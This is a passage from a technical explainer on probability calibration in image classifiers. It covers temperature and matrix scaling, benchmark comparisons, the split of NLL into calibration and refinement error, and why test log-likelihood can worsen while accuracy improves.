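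Either method can change the model's answer. If vector scaling adds 1.5 to the logit for dogs, the blurry photograph's logits become 1.95, 2.19 and 0, and the label changes from "cat" to "dog". Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form Wz + b that keeps the top class the same for every set of logits. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, so the classes must still tie after the correction. This requires all the entries of b to be equal, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A similar argument shows that W can only multiply all the logits by one positive number, apart from adding a shared constant. A more flexible correction that never changes a label must therefore be nonlinear.

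Matrix scaling's flexibility made its results worse when there were many classes. On CIFAR-100, it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 images. It raised ResNet 110's error rate from 27.83% to 38.77%, its NLL from 1.50 to 2.56 and its ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling has about a million parameters, the fit never converged. Vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling because its fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class.

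On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, NLL and error rate ranked matrix scaling and temperature scaling differently. For ResNet 110, matrix scaling gave a slightly better NLL than temperature scaling (0.2048 versus 0.2102) but raised the error rate from 6.21% to 6.42%. The same thing happened with Wide ResNet 32.

Other methods put predictions into bins. Histogram binning takes one class at a time, sorts the held-out images by the probability the model gave that class, and replaces every probability in a bin with the share of its images that belong to the class. Each image's new probabilities then need rescaling to add up to one. Because each class has its own bins, binning can change the order of an image's classes or tie two that had different probabilities. On ImageNet, there were only about 25 held-out images per class. Histogram binning improved DenseNet 161's ECE from 6.28% to 4.52%, but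 its error rate rose from 22.57% to 48.32% and its NLL from 0.93 to 1.47.

### Newer methods

*CalArena* compares temperature scaling with about twenty other methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment uses a trained model's predictions on two sets of examples from one dataset, one for fitting the correction and one for testing it. Most of the data are tabular. The vision experiments with more than two classes include 20 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four other collections, and eight on ImageNet.

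The benchmark ranks methods by how much they reduce a proper score. Unlike ECE, a proper score penalises a method that discards information in the model's predictions. The expected score is the sum of the calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the outputs would remove, and the refinement error, which no remapping can reduce because remappings use only the model's outputs. A correction that improves the expected score must therefore reduce the calibration error by at least as much.

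Temperature scaling does not change the refinement error, because it can be reversed by scaling again with a temperature of 1/T. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, make this point for two classes, where any gain in expected NLL comes entirely from a lower calibration error.

*CalArena* reports NLL but uses the Brier score for its main ranking because NLL can be infinite. The table gives average changes for selected methods over the eight ImageNet models. Positive numbers are improvements.

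| Method | Improvement in NLL | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in ECE (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.0042 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.041 | 0.0033 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 0.0032 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Vector scaling | −0.043 | 0.0000 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Isotonic regression | −4.616 | −0.0146 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
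| Histogram binning, equal-sized bins | −3.056 | −0.6506 | 2.8 | −73.7 |

Ensemble temperature scaling averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution, using fitted weights. Structured vector scaling is vector scaling with penalties that keep its parameters from fitting noise. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function for each class.

Plain temperature scaling is almost level with the best method on NLL and close behind the best on the Brier score. The ensemble version ranks first on the Brier score but third on NLL, although with only eight models the uncertainty on the NLL figures is about ±0.02. The last row supports the benchmark's case against ECE. Histogram binning with equal numbers of images per bin reduced accuracy by nearly 74 points but still improved ECE by 2.8 points.

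Temperature scaling does less well on the 20 other vision experiments. The best method there is structured matrix scaling, which fits the same formula as matrix scaling with separate penalties for different groups of parameters. It reduced NLL by 0.577 on average, compared with 0.537 for temperature scaling, and the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Matrix scaling without those penalties increased NLL by 7.6. *CalArena* doesn't include structured matrix scaling on ImageNet, where fitting a million parameters would take too long.

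Structured matrix scaling is probably the better choice for getting the best probabilities from one model with a moderate number of classes. Temperature scaling is more useful for finding out why classification error and NLL disagree, because it changes NLL and leaves classification error fixed. It also achieved 93% of structured matrix scaling's NLL improvement with a single parameter.

### Calibrated NLL

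Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's best temperature. Training leaves some models further from that temperature than others, so a comparison at T = 1 can produce almost any ranking. They therefore propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Its negative is the calibrated NLL.

In one of their ImageNet experiments, they used deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks, and gave each network a different random crop of the image. Accuracy improved, but NLL got worse because the crops were so severe that they spoiled the ensemble's calibration. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with random crops had better NLL as well as better accuracy. Temperature scaling also changed how ordinary networks compared with Bayesian methods, which average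 predictions over random variations in a network's weights. Before scaling (T = 1), several of the Bayesian methods looked better than an ordinary network. At the best temperature, the ordinary network matched them in most cases on three network designs.

Fitting the temperature requires labelled images that are in neither the training set nor the test set, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no third set. Researchers can hold back some training images, as Guo and colleagues did, but then their models have less training data than models trained on the full set, and the comparison isn't fair. They can split the test set instead, but the result then depends on the split and uses only some of the images for scoring. Ashukha and colleagues reduce this problem with a procedure they call test-time cross-validation:

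1. Divide the test images at random into two equal halves.
2. Fit T on the first half by minimising NLL, and use it to compute the NLL of the second half.
3. Swap the halves, so that the second half determines the T used to score the first.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, five in all, and average the results.

For CIFAR-10 this means ten fits, each on 5,000 images. In each round, every image is scored using a temperature fitted without its label. Repeating the procedure reduces the variation due to the choice of split, but not the variation due to having only 10,000 test images, because all five rounds use the same ones. The error from fitting T is small by comparison. By standard large-sample theory, fitting one parameter raises the expected negative log-likelihood per image by roughly 1/(2n), or 0.0001 for 5,000 images.

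Calibrated NLL describes a model together with its fitted temperature, but people don't always apply that temperature. Someone who uses a published model's probabilities unchanged gets the uncalibrated NLL, which for ResNet 110 on CIFAR-100 was 0.45 higher than the calibrated NLL. That difference is far larger than the 0.18 between ResNet 110 and the best network in the table after scaling. Calibrated NLL also still includes any miscalibration that a single temperature can't remove, as in the example with two groups of images.

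## Can the two metrics still disagree once every model is calibrated?

Even when two models are both perfectly calibrated, the one that makes more mistakes can have the lower NLL. This can happen when its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than the other model's does. Rescaling the probabilities can't remove this kind of disagreement.

### Two calibrated models in opposite orders

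In the example of the ten photographs, with model A scaled to a confidence of 0.9 and model B at 0.8, we can add a third model, C. On six photographs, C gives its answer a probability of 1 and is right every time. On the other four, it gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each and is right on two of them. C is therefore calibrated too, since it is always right at a confidence of 1 and right half the time at 0.5.

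C's loss is zero on the six photographs where it assigns one label a probability of 1. On each of the other four, its loss is ln 2 = 0.693, whether or not its predicted label is correct, so its NLL is 4 × 0.693 / 10 = 0.277. The Brier scores in the table use the one-sided form.

| Model | Confidence | Error rate | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after scaling | 0.9 on all ten | 10% | 0.325 | 0.09 |
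| B | 0.8 on all ten | 20% | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| C | 1 on six, 0.5 on four | 20% | 0.277 | 0.10 |

C makes twice as many mistakes as A but has the lower NLL. A's single mistake could be on any of the ten photographs, while C's two mistakes are both among the four it is unsure about. C's NLL would still be lower than A's, at 0.311, if its confidence on the easy photographs were 0.99 instead of 1 and it were right 99% of the time.

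Which model is better for the photo library depends on c, which is still the cost of accepting a wrong label, while a needless check costs 1 − c. When c is between 0.5 and 0.9, the library accepts all of A's labels, at a total cost of c. It sends C's four uncertain photographs to a person, two of them needlessly, at a total cost of 2(1 − c). C therefore has the lower total cost when c is above 2/3, where a wrong label costs more than twice as much as a needless check. With the NLL weights, A's advantage totals 0.86 over the values of c below 2/3, and C's totals 1.34 over those above it.

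The Brier score ranks the models the same way as the error rate here, even though it is strictly proper, like NLL. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains when calibrated forecasts have a clear ranking, using an idea from DeGroot and Fienberg (1982). One forecast is sufficient for another if randomly altering the first can produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the second. If both are calibrated, the sufficient one does at least as well under every strictly proper score.

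Both A and C are sufficient for B. Swapping one in eight of A's answers at random would reduce its accuracy from 90% to B's 80%. Tossing a coin on C's uncertain photographs and reporting a confidence of 0.8 on everything would turn C into B. But neither A nor C is sufficient for the other, because no random alteration of A's answers yields any that are certain to be right, and no alteration of C's answers can make them right more than 80% of the time. Bröcker thought it plausible that the ranking of such a pair would depend on the score, as it does for A and C.

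### Calibration error and refinement error

To see what calibration does to the NLL, group together all the images that receive exactly the same output p, where p is the full list of class probabilities. Let q be the true class frequencies within the group. The expected NLL within the group is the entropy of q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p. Averaging over all the groups gives

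expected NLL = calibration error + refinement error

calibration error = average of Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

refinement error = average of −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The calibration error is zero when every output matches the frequencies in its group, and the refinement error is zero when every group contains only one class. If we treat the ten photographs as the whole population, model A's original NLL of 0.692 splits into a calibration error of 0.367 and a refinement error of 0.325. Temperature scaling removed all the calibration error.

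DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar split for any proper score with two possible outcomes, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes. In weather forecasting, the calibration error is called the reliability term. Bröcker also writes the refinement error as the uncertainty of the outcome minus the resolution of the forecast. If cats and dogs are equally common, the uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693, which is the NLL from always giving each animal a probability of 0.5. A's resolution is then 0.368 and C's is 0.416. By this measure, C's outputs contain more information about the labels than A's, even though C's guesses are less accurate.

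When a model is fully calibrated, p equals q, and both metrics become averages of something that depends only on the forecast:

expected error = average of (1 − maxₖ pₖ)

expected NLL = average of −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

As calibrated confidence rises, expected error and expected NLL fall at different rates. With two classes, raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 80% of the expected error but only 53% of the expected NLL. Removing the other 47% of the NLL requires going from 0.9 to certainty. C reaches certainty on six photographs, and A never does.

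Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that this average entropy is the same thing as the loss left after the best possible remapping:

refinement error = min over g of the expected loss of g(p)

Here g is any rule that replaces one list of probabilities with another.

All the images in a group have the same output, so a remapping must give them all the same new forecast. Because the score is proper, no forecast for the group does better on average than its true frequencies q. The best remapping therefore replaces each p with its q, and the loss that remains is the average entropy of q. The same argument works for any proper score, with that score's own version of entropy.

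No remapping can therefore improve the expected NLL of a calibrated model. Reducing the refinement error requires outputs that retain more information about the image. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case, in which the event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. A model that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated and has an NLL of 0.693. Predicting the correct probability for each kind would lower the NLL to 0.325, but no remapping can do this because the model gives both kinds the same output.

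A model can have a low refinement error and still predict the wrong labels. For example, a model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for every cat and "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every dog has an error rate of 100%. Its refinement error is zero, because swapping the labels and raising the confidence to 1 would make every forecast perfect. Temperature scaling can't swap labels, so the best it can do is flatten the probabilities towards 0.5, where the NLL is 0.693. Real classifiers rarely fail this badly, but the example shows that temperature scaling can remove only some kinds of calibration error.

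### Estimating refinement error with one temperature

The best possible remapping is easy to define but hard to find from a limited number of images. A network's outputs usually differ from image to image, if only in the last decimal places, so each group of images with the same output contains a single image. An unrestricted remapping could then send every output to the correct label for its image, which would give zero loss on those images but be useless on new ones.

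Berta and colleagues search only a small family of remappings because a large one can fit noise in the data, as matrix scaling did on CIFAR-100. For neural networks, they recommend temperature scaling and use the loss after scaling to decide when to stop training. For two-class models that aren't neural networks, they suggest isotonic regression may work better if there are enough data.

The loss after temperature scaling is a biased estimate of the refinement error. If one temperature can't fully calibrate the model, the estimate is too high. Fitting the temperature on the same images used for scoring lowers the estimate, because the temperature partly fits the noise in those images. Calibrated NLL avoids this second bias by fitting the temperature on other data, so its expected value is the refinement error plus any calibration error that remains after scaling.

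The remaining miscalibration can hide a disagreement between the two metrics. The earlier two-class model is right 50% of the time at a confidence of 0.6 and 99% of the time at 0.9, with half the images in each group. Its error rate is 25.5%, its calibrated NLL is 0.404 and its refinement error is 0.375. A second model is calibrated, with a confidence of 0.87 on every image, an error rate of 13% and an NLL of 0.386. The second model is better on both error rate and calibrated NLL. But its refinement error is also 0.386, so completely recalibrating both models would give the less accurate one the lower NLL.

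Miscalibration that temperature scaling doesn't remove can also make the two metrics disagree. If two models have equally informative outputs, but a single temperature can fully correct the confidence of only one, the other will have the higher NLL after scaling, even if it makes slightly fewer mistakes. So if the metrics still disagree after temperature scaling, that is good evidence that the models differ in more than their general level of confidence, but not proof that they differ in refinement. One way to check is to fit a more flexible correction to both models, with enough held-out data.

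### How far apart the metrics can be

One limit applies to every model, calibrated or not. When a guess is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most 0.5. Each mistake therefore adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, and correct guesses can't subtract anything. Hence

error rate ≤ NLL / ln 2

For example, an NLL of 0.17 guarantees an error rate below 25%. This limit is loose, since the ResNet 110 trained with stochastic depth had that NLL on CIFAR-10 after scaling and an error rate of 5.64%. Once the NLL exceeds ln 2, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The error rate places no upper limit on the NLL, because one mistake can make the NLL infinite.

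Calibration narrows the possibilities. For a calibrated model with K classes and an error rate e of at most 1/2,

2e ln 2 ≤ NLL ≤ H(e) + e ln(K − 1)

where H(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the entropy of an event with probability e.

The lower limit for calibrated models is twice the one for models in general. At a confidence of 0.5, a calibrated model is right half the time, so it makes as many correct predictions as mistakes, and each correct prediction also adds ln 2 to the total negative log-likelihood. Hellman and Raviv (1970) give a short proof of this limit for any number of classes in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. With two classes, the limit is the straight line from certainty to an even split, and the graph of the entropy against the smaller probability curves above it. With more classes, they merge the most probable class with another, apply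 the result to the shorter list, and then split the merged class again.

The blurry photograph has probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for frog. Merging cat and dog leaves probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, which give a 0.10 chance of error and an entropy of 0.325, above the required 0.139. Splitting cat and dog back apart adds 0.20 to the chance of error and 0.477 to the entropy, above the required 0.277. Each step satisfies the limit, so the total does too, with a 0.30 chance of error and an entropy of 0.802, above the required 0.416.

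The upper limit comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which splits the uncertainty about the correct label into two parts. The uncertainty about whether the guess is right is at most H(e). If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability e, K − 1 classes remain, so the uncertainty about which one is correct is at most ln(K − 1).

*Relations between entropy and error probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) shows that both limits are sharp, so the error rate alone cannot give tighter ones. Models B and C both have an error rate of 20% on two classes, where the limits are 0.277 and 0.500, and each model reaches one of them exactly.

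Above an error rate of 1/2, the true minimum NLL is higher than 2e ln 2. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) gives the complete formula and credits it to Kovalevsky and later researchers. Its graph is a chain of straight lines that meets the curve −ln(1 − e) at error rates of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A model reaches the minimum only if each of its outputs splits the probability equally among some number of classes and gives the other classes zero. At an error rate of 60%, for example, 40% of the outputs would split the probability between two classes and 60% would split it among three, for an NLL of 0.94.

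*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) includes a simpler limit that holds at every error rate. In effect, a calibrated model's accuracy can't be lower than exp(−NLL), the typical probability that the model gives to the correct class.

With many classes, the range is wide. An error rate of 23.9% on 1,000 classes allows any NLL from 0.33 to 2.20. The next table gives these limits for the most accurate network on each dataset in Guo and colleagues' experiments, along with the network's NLL after temperature scaling. The limits are approximate because these networks were only approximately calibrated.

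| Dataset | Network | Error rate | Lowest NLL | NLL after scaling | Highest NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 5.64% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 24.91% | 0.35 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| ImageNet | ResNet 152 | 22.31% | 0.31 | 0.87 | 2.07 |

The range of possible error rates at a fixed NLL is just as wide. A calibrated model with ResNet 152's NLL of 0.87 on 1,000 classes could have any error rate from about 8% to 57%. Calibration therefore allows much larger ranking reversals than anyone would expect between two ordinary image classifiers.

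### Two ways to have a low NLL for a given error rate

A calibrated model's negative log-likelihood can fall below Fano's upper limit because the chance of error varies from one output to another, or because some wrong classes are more likely than others. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) divides the gap into these two parts. Models A and B reach the limit because their confidence never changes and, with two classes, there is only one wrong answer.

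C's NLL is below the limit because its chance of error varies, from zero on six photographs to one half on four. This variation accounts for the entire 0.223 difference between C's NLL and B's.

With two classes, the metrics can disagree only because of variation between images. The entropy of a single forecast determines its chance of error exactly, but the average entropy of several forecasts does not determine their average error. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of how well any model could predict perceived emotions, therefore applies Fano's inequality to each item before averaging. For C, the average NLL of 0.277 implies only that the error rate is at least 8%. Applying the inequality to each photograph and then averaging gives exactly 20%.

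With more classes, two models can have the same confidence everywhere and still distribute the remaining probability differently. Suppose two models are calibrated on CIFAR-100. One has a confidence of 0.75 on every image and spreads the other 0.25 evenly over the remaining 99 classes. Its error rate is 25% and its NLL is 1.71. The other gives 0.70 to one class and 0.30 to a second on every image, such as maple and oak. Its error rate is higher, at 30%, but its NLL is 0.61 because it rules out 98 classes every time. That also makes it the better model for someone who wants a shortlist of two.

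### A case in which the rankings always agree

Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple model of data in which these reversals can't happen. The data has two equally common classes, and each image is a list of numbers drawn from its class's normal distribution. The two distributions have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same spread in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a logit z. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) then turns z into the probability of the positive class.

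The logit is then normally distributed as well. Write m for its mean in the positive class, −m for its mean in the negative class and v for its variance in both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the positive class, given the logit z, are

[(z + m)² − (z − m)²] / (2v) = 2mz/v

The correct log-odds are therefore a constant multiple of the logit. If m is positive, temperature scaling with T = v/(2m) calibrates the classifier completely, so its NLL after scaling equals its refinement error.

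Everything else depends on the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the logit:

a = 2m/√v

Berta and colleagues call this the model's expertise level. Dividing the logits by a temperature reduces m and √v by the same factor, so it doesn't affect a. The two metrics are

error rate = Φ(−a/2)

refinement error = average of H(σ(a(u + a/2))) over u

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and u is such a variable. Both fall as a rises. If one classifier has the lower error rate, it has the larger a, and so it must also have the lower calibrated NLL.

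| Separation a | Error rate | NLL after scaling | Range for any calibrated two-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 5% | 0.127 | 0.069 to 0.199 |
| 2.56 | 10% | 0.240 | 0.139 to 0.325 |
| 1.68 | 20% | 0.429 | 0.277 to 0.500 |

The assumption about the data reduces each range to a single value. This may help explain why the two metrics usually rank similar networks in the same order after scaling. If the networks' logits have distributions of roughly the same shape, one number describes most of the difference between the networks.

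Some departures from this model only make calibration harder. If one class is more common, or the means aren't opposite, a temperature alone no longer removes all the calibration error. Berta and colleagues note that the correction then also needs an added constant, and that the equivalent with more than two classes is matrix scaling. A comparison that uses only a temperature can then go wrong because some miscalibration remains.

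The two metrics can rank fully calibrated models differently only if the outputs vary in a way that a single separation can't describe, and a mixture of easy and hard images is enough. Suppose one classifier has a separation of 2.56 on every image, which gives an error rate of 10% and an NLL of 0.240. Another has a separation of 4.65 on half the images and 1.68 on the other half, which gives error rates of 1% and 20%. Both are calibrated throughout. The second classifier has a higher overall error rate, 10.5%, but a lower NLL, 0.228. Model C is the extreme version of this mixture, with infinite separation on six photographs and zero on the other four.

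## Why can log-likelihood get worse while accuracy is still improving?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that a network's test error and test NLL can move in opposite directions during training. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100 for several hundred epochs, or passes through the training images. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, to a tenth, and both metrics improved immediately. For the rest of training, the NLL got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, or about 200 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images.

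A model overfits when further training improves its score on the training images but worsens its score on new ones. This network overfitted in NLL but not in classification error.

### After the network has learned its training images

Even when a network classifies every training image correctly, its training NLL is still above zero, so training can keep lowering it. An easy way to do this is to multiply all the logits by a number above 1, for instance by enlarging the weights in the last layer. Like a temperature below 1, this raises the network's confidence without changing its predicted classes, on test images as well as training images.

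Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits is g on every image. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)) for a correct guess and ln(1 + exp(g)) for a wrong one, which is close to g when g is large. If training doubles the gap from 4 to 8, the loss on a correct guess falls from 0.0182 to 0.0003, and the loss on a wrong guess rises from 4.02 to 8.00. The NLL then falls by 98% on a training set with no mistakes, but rises on a test set if more than 0.45% of the guesses are wrong.

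In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The test NLL rose markedly after epoch 150, when they first cut the learning rate. They averaged the NLL separately over correctly and incorrectly classified test images. The average for the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The entropy of the predictions fell in both groups, so the network was also growing more confident in its wrong answers.

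Larger logits explain why the NLL gets worse, but not why the error rate improves. The improvement must come from changes in the relative sizes of the weights, which move the boundaries between the classes.

### How fast the test loss grows

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out both effects for a linear classifier with two classes. They assumed that some linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly. In that case no finite set of weights minimises the training loss, because larger weights in the same direction always do better. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the weights are

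w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples determine the boundary because they have the largest remaining losses, so they dominate the late adjustments.

The logarithm comes from the shrinking steps. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, and each adjustment to the weights is about proportional to the remaining loss, so the adjustments add up to a total that grows as ln t. The boundary approaches its final position more slowly than the loss falls, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/ln t. Training can therefore keep improving the guesses long after the training loss has become tiny.

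If a test example is on the wrong side of the final boundary, its loss grows in proportion to ln t, so a single such example makes the test loss grow without limit.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose the decision boundary has stopped moving and 90% of the test examples are on the correct side, with a logit gap of ln t. The other 10% are on the wrong side, with a gap half as large.

| Step t | Loss on a correct guess | Loss on a wrong guess | Test NLL |
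|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.49 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 4.62 | 0.46 |

The test NLL reaches its minimum of 0.21 at about step 21. Before that, the gain on the correct guesses is larger than the loss on the wrong ones. Now suppose the boundary does move between steps 100 and 10,000, and this corrects a fifth of the mistakes, giving them the same gap as the other correct guesses. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the NLL still rises from 0.25 to 0.37. With the best temperature at each step, the NLL would instead fall from 0.21 to 0.18.

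Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights. The norm in the table measures the overall size of the weights in the last layer.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error | Validation error | Validation NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
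| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's validation errors fell by more than a quarter, but the typical probability it gave to the correct class also fell, from 0.59 to 0.31. This agrees with the theory, although the theorem doesn't cover a network whose layers are all changing at once. It also doesn't cover every training algorithm. In a small simulation, the popular algorithm Adam settled on a different boundary from gradient descent.

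Most networks are also trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which limits how far the logits can grow. Guo and colleagues found that as they increased weight decay on a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Someone who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone is therefore likely to get an overconfident network.

### Choosing when to stop

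Researchers often use early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the epoch with the best score on validation images. If the score is NLL, they may discard later versions that make fewer mistakes. Soudry and colleagues recommend choosing by validation error instead. Mukhoti and colleagues tried choosing by ECE, which improved the calibration of a network trained on NLL but led to a significantly higher test error.

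Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch with the lowest NLL after temperature scaling, then applying the fitted temperature to the network from that epoch. They argue that calibration error and refinement error, which add up to the NLL, reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest NLL before scaling is usually best for neither. Since temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error later, only the refinement error should matter when choosing the epoch.

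The two-class model with normally distributed logits shows one reason why the minima differ. In this model, the separation a determines both the error rate and the refinement error. The classifier is calibrated when the standard deviation of its logits within each class also equals a, but nothing in training keeps the two equal. If the logits grow faster than the separation, the NLL can rise while the error rate and the refinement error both fall. Berta and colleagues show the same effect in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on NLL, when they vary the penalty on large weights. The penalty that minimises calibration error is generally not the one that minimises refinement error.

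They tested the proposal on two networks, an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). They trained each network ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs, holding back 10% of the training images for validation. The table shows the average test NLL after temperature scaling, followed by the error rate, for each way of choosing the epoch.

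| Network and dataset | Lowest NLL | Lowest NLL after scaling | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161, 5.4% | 0.154, 4.9% | 0.155, 4.9% |
| ResNet 18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015, 26.8% | 0.983, 27.0% | 1.001, 26.9% |
| ResNet 18, SVHN | 0.120, 3.1% | 0.119, 3.0% | 0.124, 3.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123, 4.1% | 0.120, 3.7% | 0.122, 3.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798, 21.6% | 0.771, 21.5% | 0.791, 21.4% |
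| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109, 2.7% | 0.109, 2.7% | 0.112, 2.7% |

Choosing by scaled NLL lowered the final NLL most clearly on CIFAR-100, by about 3% for both networks. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but the error rates are practically the same. On CIFAR-10, choosing by unscaled NLL gave an error rate about half a percentage point higher than the other two rules did, and the differences in NLL are small compared with the variation between runs. On SVHN, the choice of rule made little difference.

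The CIFAR-100 result suggests that refinement can improve while the validation error rate stays the same, presumably because the network gets better at separating easy images from hard ones or at ruling out wrong classes.

These gains are modest and depend on the training recipe. Berta and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of the penalties affected how calibration error changed during training. In their most striking graph, the calibration error of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 rises while the refinement error is still falling, but they trained that model without weight decay to exaggerate the effect.

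They also compared the rules on 196 tabular datasets, whose examples are rows of numbers and categories. They used two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which builds a classifier by adding one decision tree after another. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by scaled NLL usually gave a lower final NLL than choosing by unscaled NLL. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor NLL even after scaling. On average, training stopped earliest when they chose by unscaled NLL, and later when they chose by scaled NLL or accuracy. XGBoost showed the same tendency, so the disagreement isn't limited to neural networks.

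Choosing by scaled NLL also tended to give better test accuracy than choosing by unscaled NLL, and sometimes better than choosing by validation accuracy. This advantage became visible at around 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were used for validation. Results for smaller datasets were too noisy to show which rule was best.

### Larger networks

Making a network larger can have much the same effect as training it for longer. Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of ResNets on CIFAR-100 and found that larger networks could have a lower error rate but a substantially higher ECE. A larger network can fit the training images more closely, with lower training NLL and higher confidence. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that increasing a network's size causes the higher ECE, since their experiments only show that the two go together.

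Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues measured the effect on NLL directly in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020). They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-100 at widths from 2 to 181. VGG is a convolutional design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and its standard width of 64 gives 15.3 million parameters. For each width, they tuned the weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

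At a temperature of 1, the NLL first fell as the networks grew, then rose, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. After temperature scaling, the NLL improved steadily with size, as accuracy did. In a comparison of two networks from the rising part of the curve, the larger one would therefore have had a higher raw NLL but a lower error rate and a lower calibrated NLL.

The calibrated NLL closely followed the formula c + b·sᵃ, where s is the number of parameters, c is the value the NLL approaches for very large networks, and the fitted exponent a was close to −0.5. With that exponent, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the gap between the NLL and c. The best temperature also rose with network size, which is consistent with growing overconfidence causing the bump.

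Error rate can show double descent as well. Lobacheva and colleagues note that earlier researchers found it in networks trained for far longer than usual, with no regularisation and some deliberately wrong labels. In their own experiments, calibration removed the bump in NLL, but they suggest that calibrated NLL might still have one under those conditions.

### Training losses that limit confidence

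If training on NLL makes networks overconfident, one remedy is to train on something else. Label smoothing keeps the NLL formula but changes the targets. Instead of giving the correct class a target of 1 and the others 0, it mixes those targets with a uniform distribution:

target for class k = (1 − α) · (1 if k is correct, otherwise 0) + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The training loss is lowest at a finite logit gap, ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5, so widening the gap further increases the loss.

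Focal loss takes a different approach. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class rises:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

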